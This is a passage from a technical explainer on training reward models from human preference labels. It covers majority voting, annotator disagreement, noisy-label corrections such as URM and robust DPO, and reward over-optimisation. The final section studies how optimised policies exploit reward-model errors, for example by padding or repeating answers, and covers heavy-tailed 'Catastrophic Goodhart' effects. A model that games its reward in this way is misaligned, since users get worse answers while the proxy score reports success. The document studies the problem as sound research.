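| 60% | 64.8% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 99.97% | 4.60 | 8.12 | 1.8 |

Majority voting keeps the answers in the same order, because D always has the same sign as d and grows with it. The stretching increases with the number of votes. Near a tie, D is about 1.9 times d for votes of five, and Cheng and colleagues prove that for large m this factor grows in proportion to √m, where m is the number of labels per item. In their analysis, training on every label recovers both the ranking and the scale. On two real datasets and one partly simulated one, they found that models trained on majority votes were worse calibrated and made more classification errors than models trained on every label.

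The change of scale does not affect best-of-n sampling, because the same answer still has the highest reward. It does affect reinforcement learning, which trades reward against KL divergence. The best policy weights each answer by π₀ × e^(r/β), so multiplying all rewards by 1.5 has the same effect as dividing β by 1.5.

Suppose the pair that splits annotators 70 to 30 contains the only two possible answers, the starting policy gives each a probability of 50%, and β is 0.5. With the true reward difference of 0.85, the optimised policy gives answer A 84% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.26 nats. With the learned difference of 1.29, it gives answer A 93% of the time, at 0.44 nats. A team that switched from single labels to votes of three and kept its old β would therefore move the policy further from its starting point than it intended. DPO has the same problem, because a larger reward difference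 there also means a larger change in the policy.

The team can correct for a larger reward scale by raising β to match. It can also divide the scores by a single factor, chosen so that they best predict a held-out set of individual labels. Mixing scales in one dataset is harder to correct. If the team used majority votes for its 2,400 relabelled pairs and single labels for the rest, the reward model would learn exaggerated differences for the kinds of answer in the relabelled pairs. The team can avoid this by keeping every label as a separate example.

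### When annotators want different things

So far we have treated votes as noisy readings of a shared preference. If 60% of people actually prefer A and 40% prefer B, collecting more votes makes the majority label a worse description of them. The majority label is A 65% of the time with three votes and about 98% of the time with 101. With enough votes, it is almost always A, just as it would be if everyone preferred A. Reward models trained on the three-vote and 101-vote labels would learn reward differences between A and B of 0.61 and 3.9, even though the population is the same.

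The 2024 study *Diverging Preferences* measured how common such splits are in about 10,000 pairs from the MultiPref dataset and 12,000 from HelpSteer2. It counted a pair as diverging when annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them felt more than a slight preference. By that definition, preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

Three of the researchers then examined 50 diverging pairs from each dataset to find the causes of the divergence. They grouped the causes into ten overlapping categories, four of which appear below.

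| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One prompt in MultiPref was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was a 356-word list of factors to consider, and the other was a 53-word reply that it depends on the person. An annotator could reasonably prefer either. The researchers agreed only moderately on what caused disagreements between annotators, so the percentages for each cause are rough, but differences in taste and interpretation clearly outnumbered mistakes.

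Reward models did not detect these disagreements. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict annotators' average ratings on a five-point scale scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when some strongly preferred one answer and some strongly preferred the other. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called a tie, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, then a leading reward model, gave the answer it scored higher an average 76% chance of winning.

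Training a Bradley–Terry model on every label instead of the majority vote reduced its confidence. On agreed MultiPref pairs, the average predicted probability fell from 79% to 67%, which is the direction the derivation above predicts. But it did not make disputed pairs easier to identify. A disputed pair had a smaller score difference than an agreed one in 46% of comparisons with majority votes and 44% with every label, where guessing would give 50%. Preference accuracy was also slightly lower with every label, at 64.8% against 66.3%, though with 500 test pairs this gap could be due to chance.

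In theory, vote shares should produce small score differences on disputed pairs, so this result seriously qualifies the theory. The reward model has to predict from the text alone which pairs will divide people, and a few labels on each of 10,000 pairs may not be enough for it to learn that. A single score also cannot distinguish a pair that nobody cares about from one that people feel strongly about in opposite directions, since both should have a score difference near zero.

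*Diverging Preferences* tried a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer. Its accuracy matched that of the standard models, and it ranked disputed pairs correctly 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. This is better than guessing but far too unreliable to replace repeated labels.

### Several rewards instead of one

Even if a reward model captures a 60:40 split perfectly, the policy may not preserve it. Suppose again that there are two answers and the starting policy gives each half the time. With a reward difference of 0.41 and β at 1, the optimised policy gives answer A 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, which makes the optimisation stronger, it gives A 98% of the time.

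*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models and a separate policy for each. The set of reward models is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the weighted share of models that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. For example, if 60% of annotators prefer A, three of five equally weighted models should score it higher. The system could show a user answers from several policies, choose the policy that suits the user, or pick one at random with probability proportional to its weight.

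They prove that the number of rewards needed grows only as 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error in the shares, and does not depend on the number of annotators. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of rewards is computationally intractable in general, so they build the set one model at a time. The first reward model trains on vote shares, and each later one trains on the remaining errors.

Halpern and colleagues tested this on four datasets, including MultiPref, where the average majority was only 63%. Two to four rewards were enough to beat the best possible single reward on each dataset. That single reward is a weaker baseline than it sounds, because the comparison counts only which answer it ranks higher, not by how much. For a pair that splits annotators 60:40 in favour of A, the single reward is treated as predicting 100% for A, which gives a squared error of 0.16. A Bradley–Terry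 reward with a difference of 0.41 would predict 60% and have no error. The stronger argument for several rewards is that they can lead to different policies, but the experiments used best-of-100 sampling as a stand-in for training those policies.

The members of such a set may not correspond to real groups of people. If 40% of annotators prefer short answers and 40% prefer informal ones, we can't tell from vote shares alone whether they are the same people.

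Vote shares also don't measure how strongly annotators prefer one answer to the other. Suppose 60% of annotators value A over B by 2 units of reward, and the other 40% value B over A by 5. On average B is better by 0.8 units, but if each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, A wins about 53% of the votes. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues explain in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) that a standard reward model fitted to such a mixed group ranks answers by how often they win comparisons, so it may not favour the answer with the highest average value, however much data it has.

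One proposal is to record how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. Under a standard psychological model of decisions, choices and times together are enough to recover the average preference, even if each annotator makes only one choice. The method has been tested on synthetic data and in an experiment on choices between earlier and later rewards. With language-model answers, annotators would spend much of the time reading, and the team would have to separate that from the time spent deciding.

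### What the votes stand for

Whether a minority vote is an error to remove or a view to preserve depends on why the team asked people for labels. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles for annotators, each of which supports a different way of combining their labels.

Annotators may be applying the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. For example, a company that wants its model to follow a written policy on medical advice asks annotators which answer fits the policy. Disagreement is then mostly noise around one intended answer, so a majority vote is reasonable, and the designers can overrule it whenever they think it is wrong. It is also reasonable to weight annotators by how well they match the designers' own labels.

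Annotators may instead be providing evidence. If the question is whether an answer is factually correct, expertise matters, and a majority of independent judges who are each right more often than not will usually be right. If the question is what a community finds offensive, the team wants to know how opinion is divided. In that case, Coyne recommends keeping the share of annotators who chose each label, and the annotators should be a representative sample of the community.

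Finally, annotators may have some authority to decide how the model should behave, much as a citizens' panel might. Majority rule is a common way to settle disagreements, and here it is justified by fairness rather than accuracy. Coyne notes that this justification is more persuasive when people who lose one vote have a chance to win others, so it is weaker for a group that is outvoted on every pair. Dawid–Skene weights would be inappropriate, because an annotator's right to a vote does not depend on agreeing with the others. Coyne also argues that annotators have this authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. A pool of contractors chosen by a screening test would not meet these conditions.

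When an annotator gives one overall preference because an answer is accurate, short and polite, that label combines evidence about a fact, a taste and perhaps company policy. Coyne's main recommendation is to ask about these dimensions separately and combine the labels for each in its own way. For the 2,400 relabelled pairs, the team could use Dawid–Skene for factual accuracy and vote shares for length and tone, although separate questions would take more of the annotators' time. Whichever rules it chooses, the team should store every label with an anonymous annotator code, because it can't recover individual votes from a majority.

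## Training a reward model on labels that are partly wrong

Under the team's plan, 22,000 pairs have only one label each, and about 5,500 of those labels are wrong. Voting can't correct them, so the team has to train its reward model on data that contains them.

### What random flips do to the reward

Suppose a share p of annotators would prefer answer A to answer B, and each label has a probability ε (the flip rate) of recording the opposite of what the annotator prefers. A label then favours A if the annotator preferred A and the label is right, or if the annotator preferred B and the label is wrong. The total probability is

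(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If each label is flipped with probability ε, the probability that a label favours A over B always lies between ε and 1 − ε. At a flip rate of 25%, a pair on which everyone prefers A still gets a quarter of its labels for B. The best-fitting reward difference for that pair is log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.1, which is the largest possible for any pair at that flip rate.

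| True difference | Annotators who prefer A | Labels that favour A | Best-fitting difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 88% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 98% | 74% | 1.05 |

The better answer still wins most of the labels in every row, so the ranking stays correct. But small differences shrink to 1 − 2ε of their true size, which is half here, and large ones bunch together below 1.1. Between the last two rows, the true difference doubles but the fitted one rises by only 0.25.

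The limit of 1.1 applies when each pair is fitted separately. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so its differences have to add up, and the shrunken differences don't. If A's true score is 2 above B's and B's is 2 above C's, fitting each pair separately gives differences of 0.80 between A and B and 0.80 between B and C, but 1.05 between A and C instead of 1.60. The fitted scores are a compromise between these values. When a dataset compares all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by how often they win, and random flips leave that ranking unchanged on average. If some pairs are compared more often than others, the ranking may change.

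### Why real training does worse

When the number of labels is limited, flipped labels weaken the signal without reducing the random variation around it. By the rule that a label's value is proportional to (2q − 1)², where q is the labels' accuracy, 30,000 labels at 75% accuracy carry about as much information as 7,500 correct ones.

A large model can also memorise individual errors. Let Δ be the score of the recorded winner minus the score of the recorded loser. Training on a label pushes Δ upwards with a strength of 1 − σ(Δ), which is 0.95 when the model scores the recorded winner 3 points below the loser and 0.05 when it scores the winner 3 points above. If the model already ranks a pair correctly by 3 points, a wrong label therefore pushes about 20 times as hard as a correct one. For this reason, Wang, Liu and colleagues consider the ordinary loss prone to overfitting errors (*Unbiased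 Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, 2026).

If the dataset has many similar pairs, with three correct labels for every wrong one, the difference in reward stays at 1.1. But a model with enough parameters can fit a wrong label using a feature unique to that pair, such as an unusual phrase, without changing the rewards for the other pairs. The limit of 1.1 then no longer applies, and the model may be confidently wrong about that pair and any new answer that shares the feature.

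### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu, who ran the choice-blindness experiment, also measured how reversed labels affect a reward model. Wu made five versions of the 160,800 HH-RLHF training pairs, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels reversed at random, and trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) on each. Wu left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged.

The average reward margin on the test pairs halved when about 16% of the labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. These rates are close to the formula's predictions. In the ideal fit, a very small margin halves when 25% of labels are flipped, and a margin of 3 halves at 15%. Wu suggests that larger models tolerate more flipped labels, but the two models differ in design as well as size.

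Accuracy changed much less. For DeBERTa it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30% and 17.4 points with 50%, which left it at chance. The 4.5-point fall is about a quarter of the distance to chance, so Wu's description of accuracy as virtually unchanged at moderate levels of corruption is a little too strong. The test labels also contain errors. If a quarter of them are wrong at random, measured accuracy moves only half as far as real accuracy, and the real fall at 30% would be about 9 points. Even so, a team without the uncorrupted model for comparison would have no reason to suspect a problem.

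HH-RLHF already contained wrong labels before these flips. If 25% of the original labels were wrong, reversing a random 16% would bring the total to about 33%, and reversing 33% would bring it to about 41%. The thresholds of 16% and 33% are therefore the shares of labels flipped, not the total share of wrong labels that a reward model can tolerate.

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing the pairs with the widest margins left most of the signal intact, but reversing those with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it. The DeBERTa model trained with the close pairs reversed disagreed with the original model on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the clear pairs were reversed. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing disproportionately to what a reward model learns. That agrees with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a label gives the most information about the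 difference in reward when either answer is about equally likely to be chosen, as with two very different answers of similar quality. The result may also be partly due to Wu reversing every close pair, whereas annotators who couldn't tell the answers apart would get about half of them right. The experiment therefore shows the harm from consistent errors on close pairs, which is greater than the harm from guessing.

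Wu then ran a best-of-n test, generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and having each reward model pick the best of n, for n up to 64. The gold reward was the score from the reward model trained on the original labels. Selection raised it by 0.335 when the selecting model was trained on those labels, but with half the labels reversed the gain was about zero, no better than choosing at random. The test therefore measures how far flipped labels move a model from the one trained on the original labels, not from human judgement, and it treats any errors in those labels as correct. Wu also reports that every corrupted model gave its own selections higher scores as n increased, but this is true of any scoring rule because the maximum of a larger sample is higher.

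### Random labels are not always wrong

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, ran a similar test with graded labels. They used HelpSteer2, where annotators choose one of seven grades, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". They replaced some of the grades with random ones, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the resulting data, and evaluated it on the benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench.

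A random grade points the wrong way only three times in seven, points the right way equally often, and is otherwise a tie. The table's second column shows the share of labels that random replacement would reverse if no original grade were a tie.

| Labels replaced at random | Labels reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
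| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The result for 50% random labels is therefore evidence about the effect of flipping roughly 21% of labels. Inattentive annotators choosing between two answers also pick the right one half the time by chance, so if 20% of labels come from people who click at random, only 10% of all labels are wrong as a result.

The fall from 0.843 to 0.804 at 25% may be partly chance. Afsharrad and colleagues also tried moving grades up or down by one level, and RewardBench scores ranged from 0.808 to 0.846 with no clear trend, even when they moved every grade. That spread is nearly as large as the fall, and some of it is probably variation between training runs. One-level shifts are mostly harmless because they can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

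### Corrections that use a known flip rate

If the team knows ε, it can change the loss to allow for flips. The ordinary loss on one label is ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ).

Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain:

loss = (1 − ε) ℓ(Δ) + ε ℓ(−Δ)

For a pair with one label, the smoothed loss is lowest at a score difference of log 3 when ε is 0.25, so training doesn't push the scores further apart. That limits memorisation, but it doesn't correct the flipped labels. They already shrink the fitted difference, and smoothing shrinks it again. If 75% of the labels on similar pairs are correct, smoothing reduces the effective share of correct labels to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%, and the fitted difference falls from 1.1 to 0.5.

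Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a loss that equals the clean loss on average:

loss = [(1 − ε) ℓ(Δ) − ε ℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.25, the corrected loss is 1.5 ℓ(Δ) − 0.5 ℓ(−Δ). If the model scores the better answer 1 higher, a correct label has a loss of 1.5 × 0.313 − 0.5 × 1.313 = −0.19, and a wrong label has a loss of 1.5 × 1.313 − 0.5 × 0.313 = 1.81. With three correct labels for every wrong one, the average loss is 0.31, the same as for a correct label without the correction.

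The correction makes the loss vary more, because the gap between the losses for a correct and a wrong label doubles from 1 to 2. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the trained policy's error that grows as 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. At ε = 0.25 the bound doubles, so the team would need four times as many labels to offset this. At ε = 0.4 it would need 25 times as many.

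The unbiased loss has another weakness on pairs with one label. As Δ grows, the loss keeps falling towards minus infinity, at a rate of 0.5 per unit when ε is 0.25, whereas the ordinary loss levels off at zero. If a model can memorise single pairs, the unbiased loss therefore encourages this more than the ordinary loss does, unless something else limits the model's scores.

A third option is to use the actual probability of the recorded label:

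loss = −log[(1 − ε) σ(Δ) + ε σ(−Δ)]

Wang and colleagues derive the same loss, up to a constant, by working backwards from the observed preference probability to the true one. They call it the unbiased reward model (URM) loss. It is less prone to memorisation, because a label has little influence once the model's scores strongly contradict it. At Δ = −3 and ε = 0.25, the push falls from 0.95 under the ordinary loss to 0.08. However, an early mistake by the model could persist, because a correct label that its scores strongly contradict also has little influence.

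Wang and colleagues compared the losses on Anthropic's helpfulness data and on Reddit summaries, using two language models with about 2 and 3 billion parameters. They reversed an extra 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. For each test prompt, the language model wrote 20 answers, the reward model chose one, and GPT-5 compared that answer with the language model's default answer. The table averages the win rates over both datasets and both models.

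| Loss | 0% reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Label smoothing | 76.5% | 71.3% | 63.2% |
| Unbiased loss | 74.9% | 73.0% | 64.5% |
| URM | 78.3% | 76.0% | 70.0% |

Label smoothing and the unbiased loss helped only slightly, and mostly when 40% of the labels were reversed. URM did best on average at every noise level, but individual results varied widely. On the helpfulness data with 40% reversed, the answers chosen by the smaller model's ordinary reward model won only 43.9% of comparisons with the default answers, while those chosen by URM won 58.2%. On the same data with 20% reversed, the unbiased loss narrowly beat URM.

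The results in the 0% column also reflect any errors already in the original datasets. Wang and colleagues tuned each method's settings, including the assumed flip rate for URM, so a team using these methods would need its own trustworthy standard to tune against.

The unbiased loss was much more useful in DPO. In the same study, it raised win rates by an average of about 15 points with 40% of labels reversed and about 7.5 points with none reversed. The 7.5-point gain may come partly from correcting for errors already in the data and partly from the loss changing how strongly DPO optimises the policy, which would help even with perfect labels.

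### Choosing the flip rate

The pilot's estimate of 25% may not be the right value of ε, because it includes disagreement on near ties, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for. In a simulation, Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000 labels from that model, and 33.6% differed from the labels a noiseless judge would have given. None of these was a flip in the sense used here, so correcting with ε = 0.336 would have been a mistake.

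Suppose people divide 70 to 30 on a pair and nobody mislabels it. The correct reward difference is then 0.85. Correcting for an assumed error rate of ε = 0.25 would give an estimate that (0.70 − 0.25)/0.5, or 90%, prefer the first answer, and a target difference of 2.2. If people divided 80 to 20, the same correction would attribute all the disagreement to error and set no limit on the difference.

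Wang and colleagues prove that setting ε too high is harmless for URM, but their proof assumes that everyone truly prefers the same answer. The team would be safer setting ε to the annotators' error rate on clear pairs, such as the hidden test questions. If annotators get 8% of those wrong, 8% is easier to defend than 25%, although they may make more errors on ordinary pairs.

Annotators may also be wrong more often in one direction than the other, for instance because they favour the answer shown first. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that randomising the order of the answers turns the two unequal error rates into a single one. If annotators are wrong 10% of the time when the first answer is better and 40% of the time when the second is, and each case is equally common, the combined rate is 25%. Randomisation can't even out errors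 that depend on the answers themselves, such as those caused by a preference for longer answers.

### Finding the wrong labels

Instead of adjusting the loss for every pair, the team could try to find the wrong labels and remove or reverse them. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, derive a limit on how well any such method can work. Suppose the true reward difference d is known, and a label is as likely to be flipped as not. The best possible guess about whether it is flipped is wrong with probability

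1 / (1 + e^|d|)

When the rewards of two answers differ by 1, 27% of people would prefer the worse answer, and when they differ by 3, 5% would. Identifying every flipped label among 30,000 would require differences above about log 30,000, or 10.3, at which only one person in 30,000 would prefer the worse answer.

A surprising label may be a genuine minority choice rather than an error. With a flip rate of 25% and a true score difference of 1, a label that favours the lower-scoring answer has a 48% chance of being a flip, so reversing it would introduce an error more often than it corrected one. At a difference of 3, the chance is 87%. A flip and a genuine choice are equally likely at a difference of log 3 (about 1.1), so even with a perfect reward model, it makes sense to distrust only labels that contradict a larger difference.

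Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, filter labels without any clean data. They train with a version of DPO in which a label's influence falls toward zero as the model assigns it a lower probability. They then estimate the share of flipped labels from how much of the dataset the model fails to explain, and remove that share, starting with the least probable labels.

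On Anthropic's dialogue data, the method estimated that about 25% of the preference labels were flipped. Removing the flagged pairs raised GPT-4 win rates for every training method tested, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat the special loss on the original data. In many of the removed pairs, both answers complied with a harmful request, so annotators had no good answer to choose.

The estimated share of flipped labels was nearly exact in dialogue tests with randomly planted flips. In a test on film reviews, it was accurate when up to 20% of labels were flipped, but at 40% the estimate was 24% with the default setting and 41% with another. Fujisawa and colleagues had also removed close pairs from the film-review data before planting the flips, which made the errors easier to find. Their theory assumes that a correct model would give every flipped label a probability close to zero, which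 is false for near ties.

*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each label has been flipped, but these estimates can be misleading when the errors are on hard pairs. With 5% of labels flipped, all on hard pairs, the method gave a wrong label a higher probability of being flipped than a correct one only 29% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure rose to 49% with 20% flipped and 59% with 30%. Filtering labels this way would mostly have removed correct ones.

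### Errors that depend on the pair

Loss corrections with a single ε assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Pan and colleagues developed a method, SelectiveRM, for the more realistic case in which some answers are harder to judge than others. It works on ratings of single answers instead of pairs, in these steps:

1. Convert each answer to a vector that represents its meaning.
2. Calculate the cost of matching each label to each of the reward model's predictions. The cost is low when the two answers are similar in meaning and the label agrees with the prediction.
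3. Find the cheapest way to match a fixed share of the data, leaving the rest out.
4. Update the reward model on the matched data and repeat.

SelectiveRM leaves out an answer when its label conflicts with the predictions for similar answers. When errors were deliberately added to the labels, it cut the average squared error on a clean test set from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, about a quarter, and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF, just over a third. The best of 15 competing methods reached 0.066 and 0.062, so most of the improvement came from handling noise at all rather than from this particular method.

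SelectiveRM doesn't require information about which answers are difficult, but it does require setting the share of labels to keep. It worked best when that share was close to one minus the flip rate. It also fails when errors are consistent. If annotators overrate every long answer, their labels on similar long answers agree with one another, so the method keeps them.

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested consistent errors by reversing labels according to answer length, so that shorter answers won more often. Dr. DPO, an existing method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO when at least 20% of the labels were reversed this way.

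Their own method, GAPO, held up better without estimating the flip rate. For each batch of pairs, it shifts the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin. GAPO then gives less weight in training to the pairs whose margins fall furthest. In tests with planted errors, wrong labels were more common among those pairs. GAPO's advantage was smaller with ordinary random flips. On a 7-billion-parameter model with 20% of labels reversed, it scored 27.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 27.4% for Dr. DPO. No method of this kind can determine from the labels alone whether annotators are mistaken about length or prefer shorter answers.

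### Checks for hidden corruption

A team can look for problems in batches of labels by comparing the reward margins they produce. It could train the same model separately on equal numbers of labels from different weeks or groups of annotators, then measure each version's average margin on the same held-out pairs. If one batch produces a much smaller margin, its labels are worth inspecting. The training settings have to be identical, because longer training also widens margins. A batch with more near ties would also produce smaller margins, even if its labels contained no errors.

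Repeating each training run with different random seeds shows how much of a difference between models is due to chance. With five seeds per condition, a statistical test in Wu's study detected every level of corruption, including 10%. A test comparing single models, using only the pairs that exactly one of them got right, detected 10% corruption in 64% of comparisons and 20% corruption in all of them. Both tests compared the corrupted models with models trained on the original labels. Teams rarely have a batch they know is clean. Without one, these tests can show that two batches differ but not which is worse, and they can't detect an error that both batches share.

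If careful annotators relabel 400 randomly chosen pairs, the team can estimate how often they disagree with the original labels to within about 4 percentage points. The sample should be random. If the team picked the 2,400 pairs for extra labels because of their high training loss, using those pairs would overstate the disagreement rate. Splitting the results by reward margin would show whether most disagreements are over near ties or are errors on clear pairs.

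Relabelling can also expose faults that annotators did not cause. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback whose correction changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. Someone found the bug months after the dataset's release by reading the data.

Finally, the team should check whether the reward model favours longer answers. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. With half the labels reversed, the model still tended to score longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Labels reversed half the time carry no information about length on average, so this tendency must have come from the model or its training. The team can compare the reward model's accuracy on relabelled pairs where people preferred the shorter answer with its accuracy on pairs where they preferred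 the longer one. If the first is far lower, the model is relying on length more than people do.

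## How optimising against a reward model makes answers worse

Optimisation will select good answers and also answers that the reward model overrates, however carefully the team trains the model. Depending on which answers the model overrates, this either reduces the gain or makes the answers worse.

### Errors that only shrink the gain

Let X be an answer's gold reward and Z the reward model's error on it, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. Suppose X and Z are independent and both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The best prediction of X from the proxy reward is then a straight line with slope

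Cov(X, X + Z) / Var(X + Z) = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

This slope is the share of a gain in proxy reward that is also a gain in gold reward. If X and Z have equal variances, the share is one half. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 1, which gives the proxy reward a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 sampling raises the proxy reward by 2.50 and the gold reward by 1.25. Best-of-1,000 sampling raises the proxy reward by 4.58 and the gold reward by 2.29. With a perfect reward model, the gold reward would rise by 1.77 for best-of-16 and 3.24 for best-of-1,000.

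The gains are disappointing, but more optimisation still helps. Even if the errors had nine times the variance of the gold reward, a tenth of every gain in the proxy reward would be real. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only kind of error, the gold reward would always rise with the proxy reward, so it can't explain a fall in the gold reward.

A weaker guarantee holds even if the distributions aren't normal. If errors are independent of quality, a better answer is at least as likely as a worse one to exceed any given score. Favouring answers only for their high scores therefore can't reduce the average gold reward below its starting value. If a policy optimised this way ends up worse than it started, the reward model's errors must be related to answer quality.

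### Answers unlike the training data

The reward model's errors become related to answer quality when optimisation produces answers unlike those in its training data. Suppose, for example, that the starting policy's answers average 100 words, with a standard deviation of 25. Longer answers are better up to 200 words because they explain more, but any words beyond that are padding. Let the gold reward be 4L − L², where L is the answer's length in hundreds of words.

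Almost all the labelled answers are shorter than 200 words, and in this range a correct label nearly always favours the longer answer in a pair. A reward model that adds 2 points for every 100 words therefore orders almost every pair correctly. Its slope also matches that of the gold reward at the average length.

If lengths follow a normal distribution, optimising this score with a KL penalty raises the average length and leaves the spread unchanged. Raising the average by k standard deviations gives a KL divergence of k²/2 nats from the original distribution.

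| Average length | KL divergence | Change in proxy reward | Change in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0 nats | 0 | 0 |
| 150 words | 2 nats | +1 | +0.75 |
| 200 words | 8 nats | +2 | +1 |
| 300 words | 32 nats | +4 | 0 |
| 400 words | 72 nats | +6 | −3 |

At first, most of the gain in proxy reward reflects real improvement. That improvement is gone by 32 nats, and by 72 nats the policy is much worse than at the start, even though the labels contain no errors.

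Real policies do something similar. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a policy trained against a single reward model. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy named the right one and then repeated, in slightly different words, that the airport was a major hub for several airlines.

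### Heavy tails and uneven errors

A reward model can also fail because a few of its errors are very large. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as the value grows. The normal distribution has a light tail.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ when t is large. The starting policy then produces an answer with an error above 10,000 once in a trillion attempts. A new policy that produces such answers once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average proxy reward at least 10 points higher. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.02 nats. The gold reward hardly changes, because 99.9% of the answers still come from the starting policy and the rest are unusual only in the size of their errors.

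Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the proxy reward has a heavy tail, some policies can score arbitrarily high on it with little or no gain in gold reward, however small the permitted KL divergence. They also study keeping only answers that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than the gold reward, raising the threshold increases the average gold reward at first, but the average then falls back to, but not below, its starting value. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the gold reward keeps growing as the KL penalty weakens.

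A KL limit alone gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes limiting a different measure of distance, the Rényi divergence, to restrict how much weight a policy can give to extreme scores. The paper proves that this keeps the reward bounded for many heavy-tailed distributions.

But heavy tails are probably not the usual cause of over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter chat model with an open reward model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They tested only two reward models and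 could not search every possible sequence, but they conclude that the fall Gao and colleagues observed probably came from reward errors that were related to answer quality.

Such errors need not be large or biased in any direction. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the gold reward has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 2 on answers within one standard deviation of the average, and it scores all other answers exactly. Keeping only answers that the model scores above 1 raises the average gold reward to 0.74, but keeping only those it scores above 3 raises it to just 0.34. Very few answers are truly that good, so nearly all that score above 3 are ordinary answers that the model has overrated.

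### How far the gold reward rises before it falls

Gao and colleagues made the foundational measurements of over-optimisation in 2022. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to produce 100,000 error-free labels, kept 10,000 for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

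In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold reward, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how much gold reward the policy gains per unit of d before losses set in. It is the curve's initial slope for best-of-n and the gain at d = 1, where log d is zero, for reinforcement learning. The coefficient β describes how quickly further optimisation loses its value. Both depend on the reward model, its training data and the optimisation method.

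Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n,

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α / (2β)

The gain at that point is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning,

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1)

The gain there is β times d.

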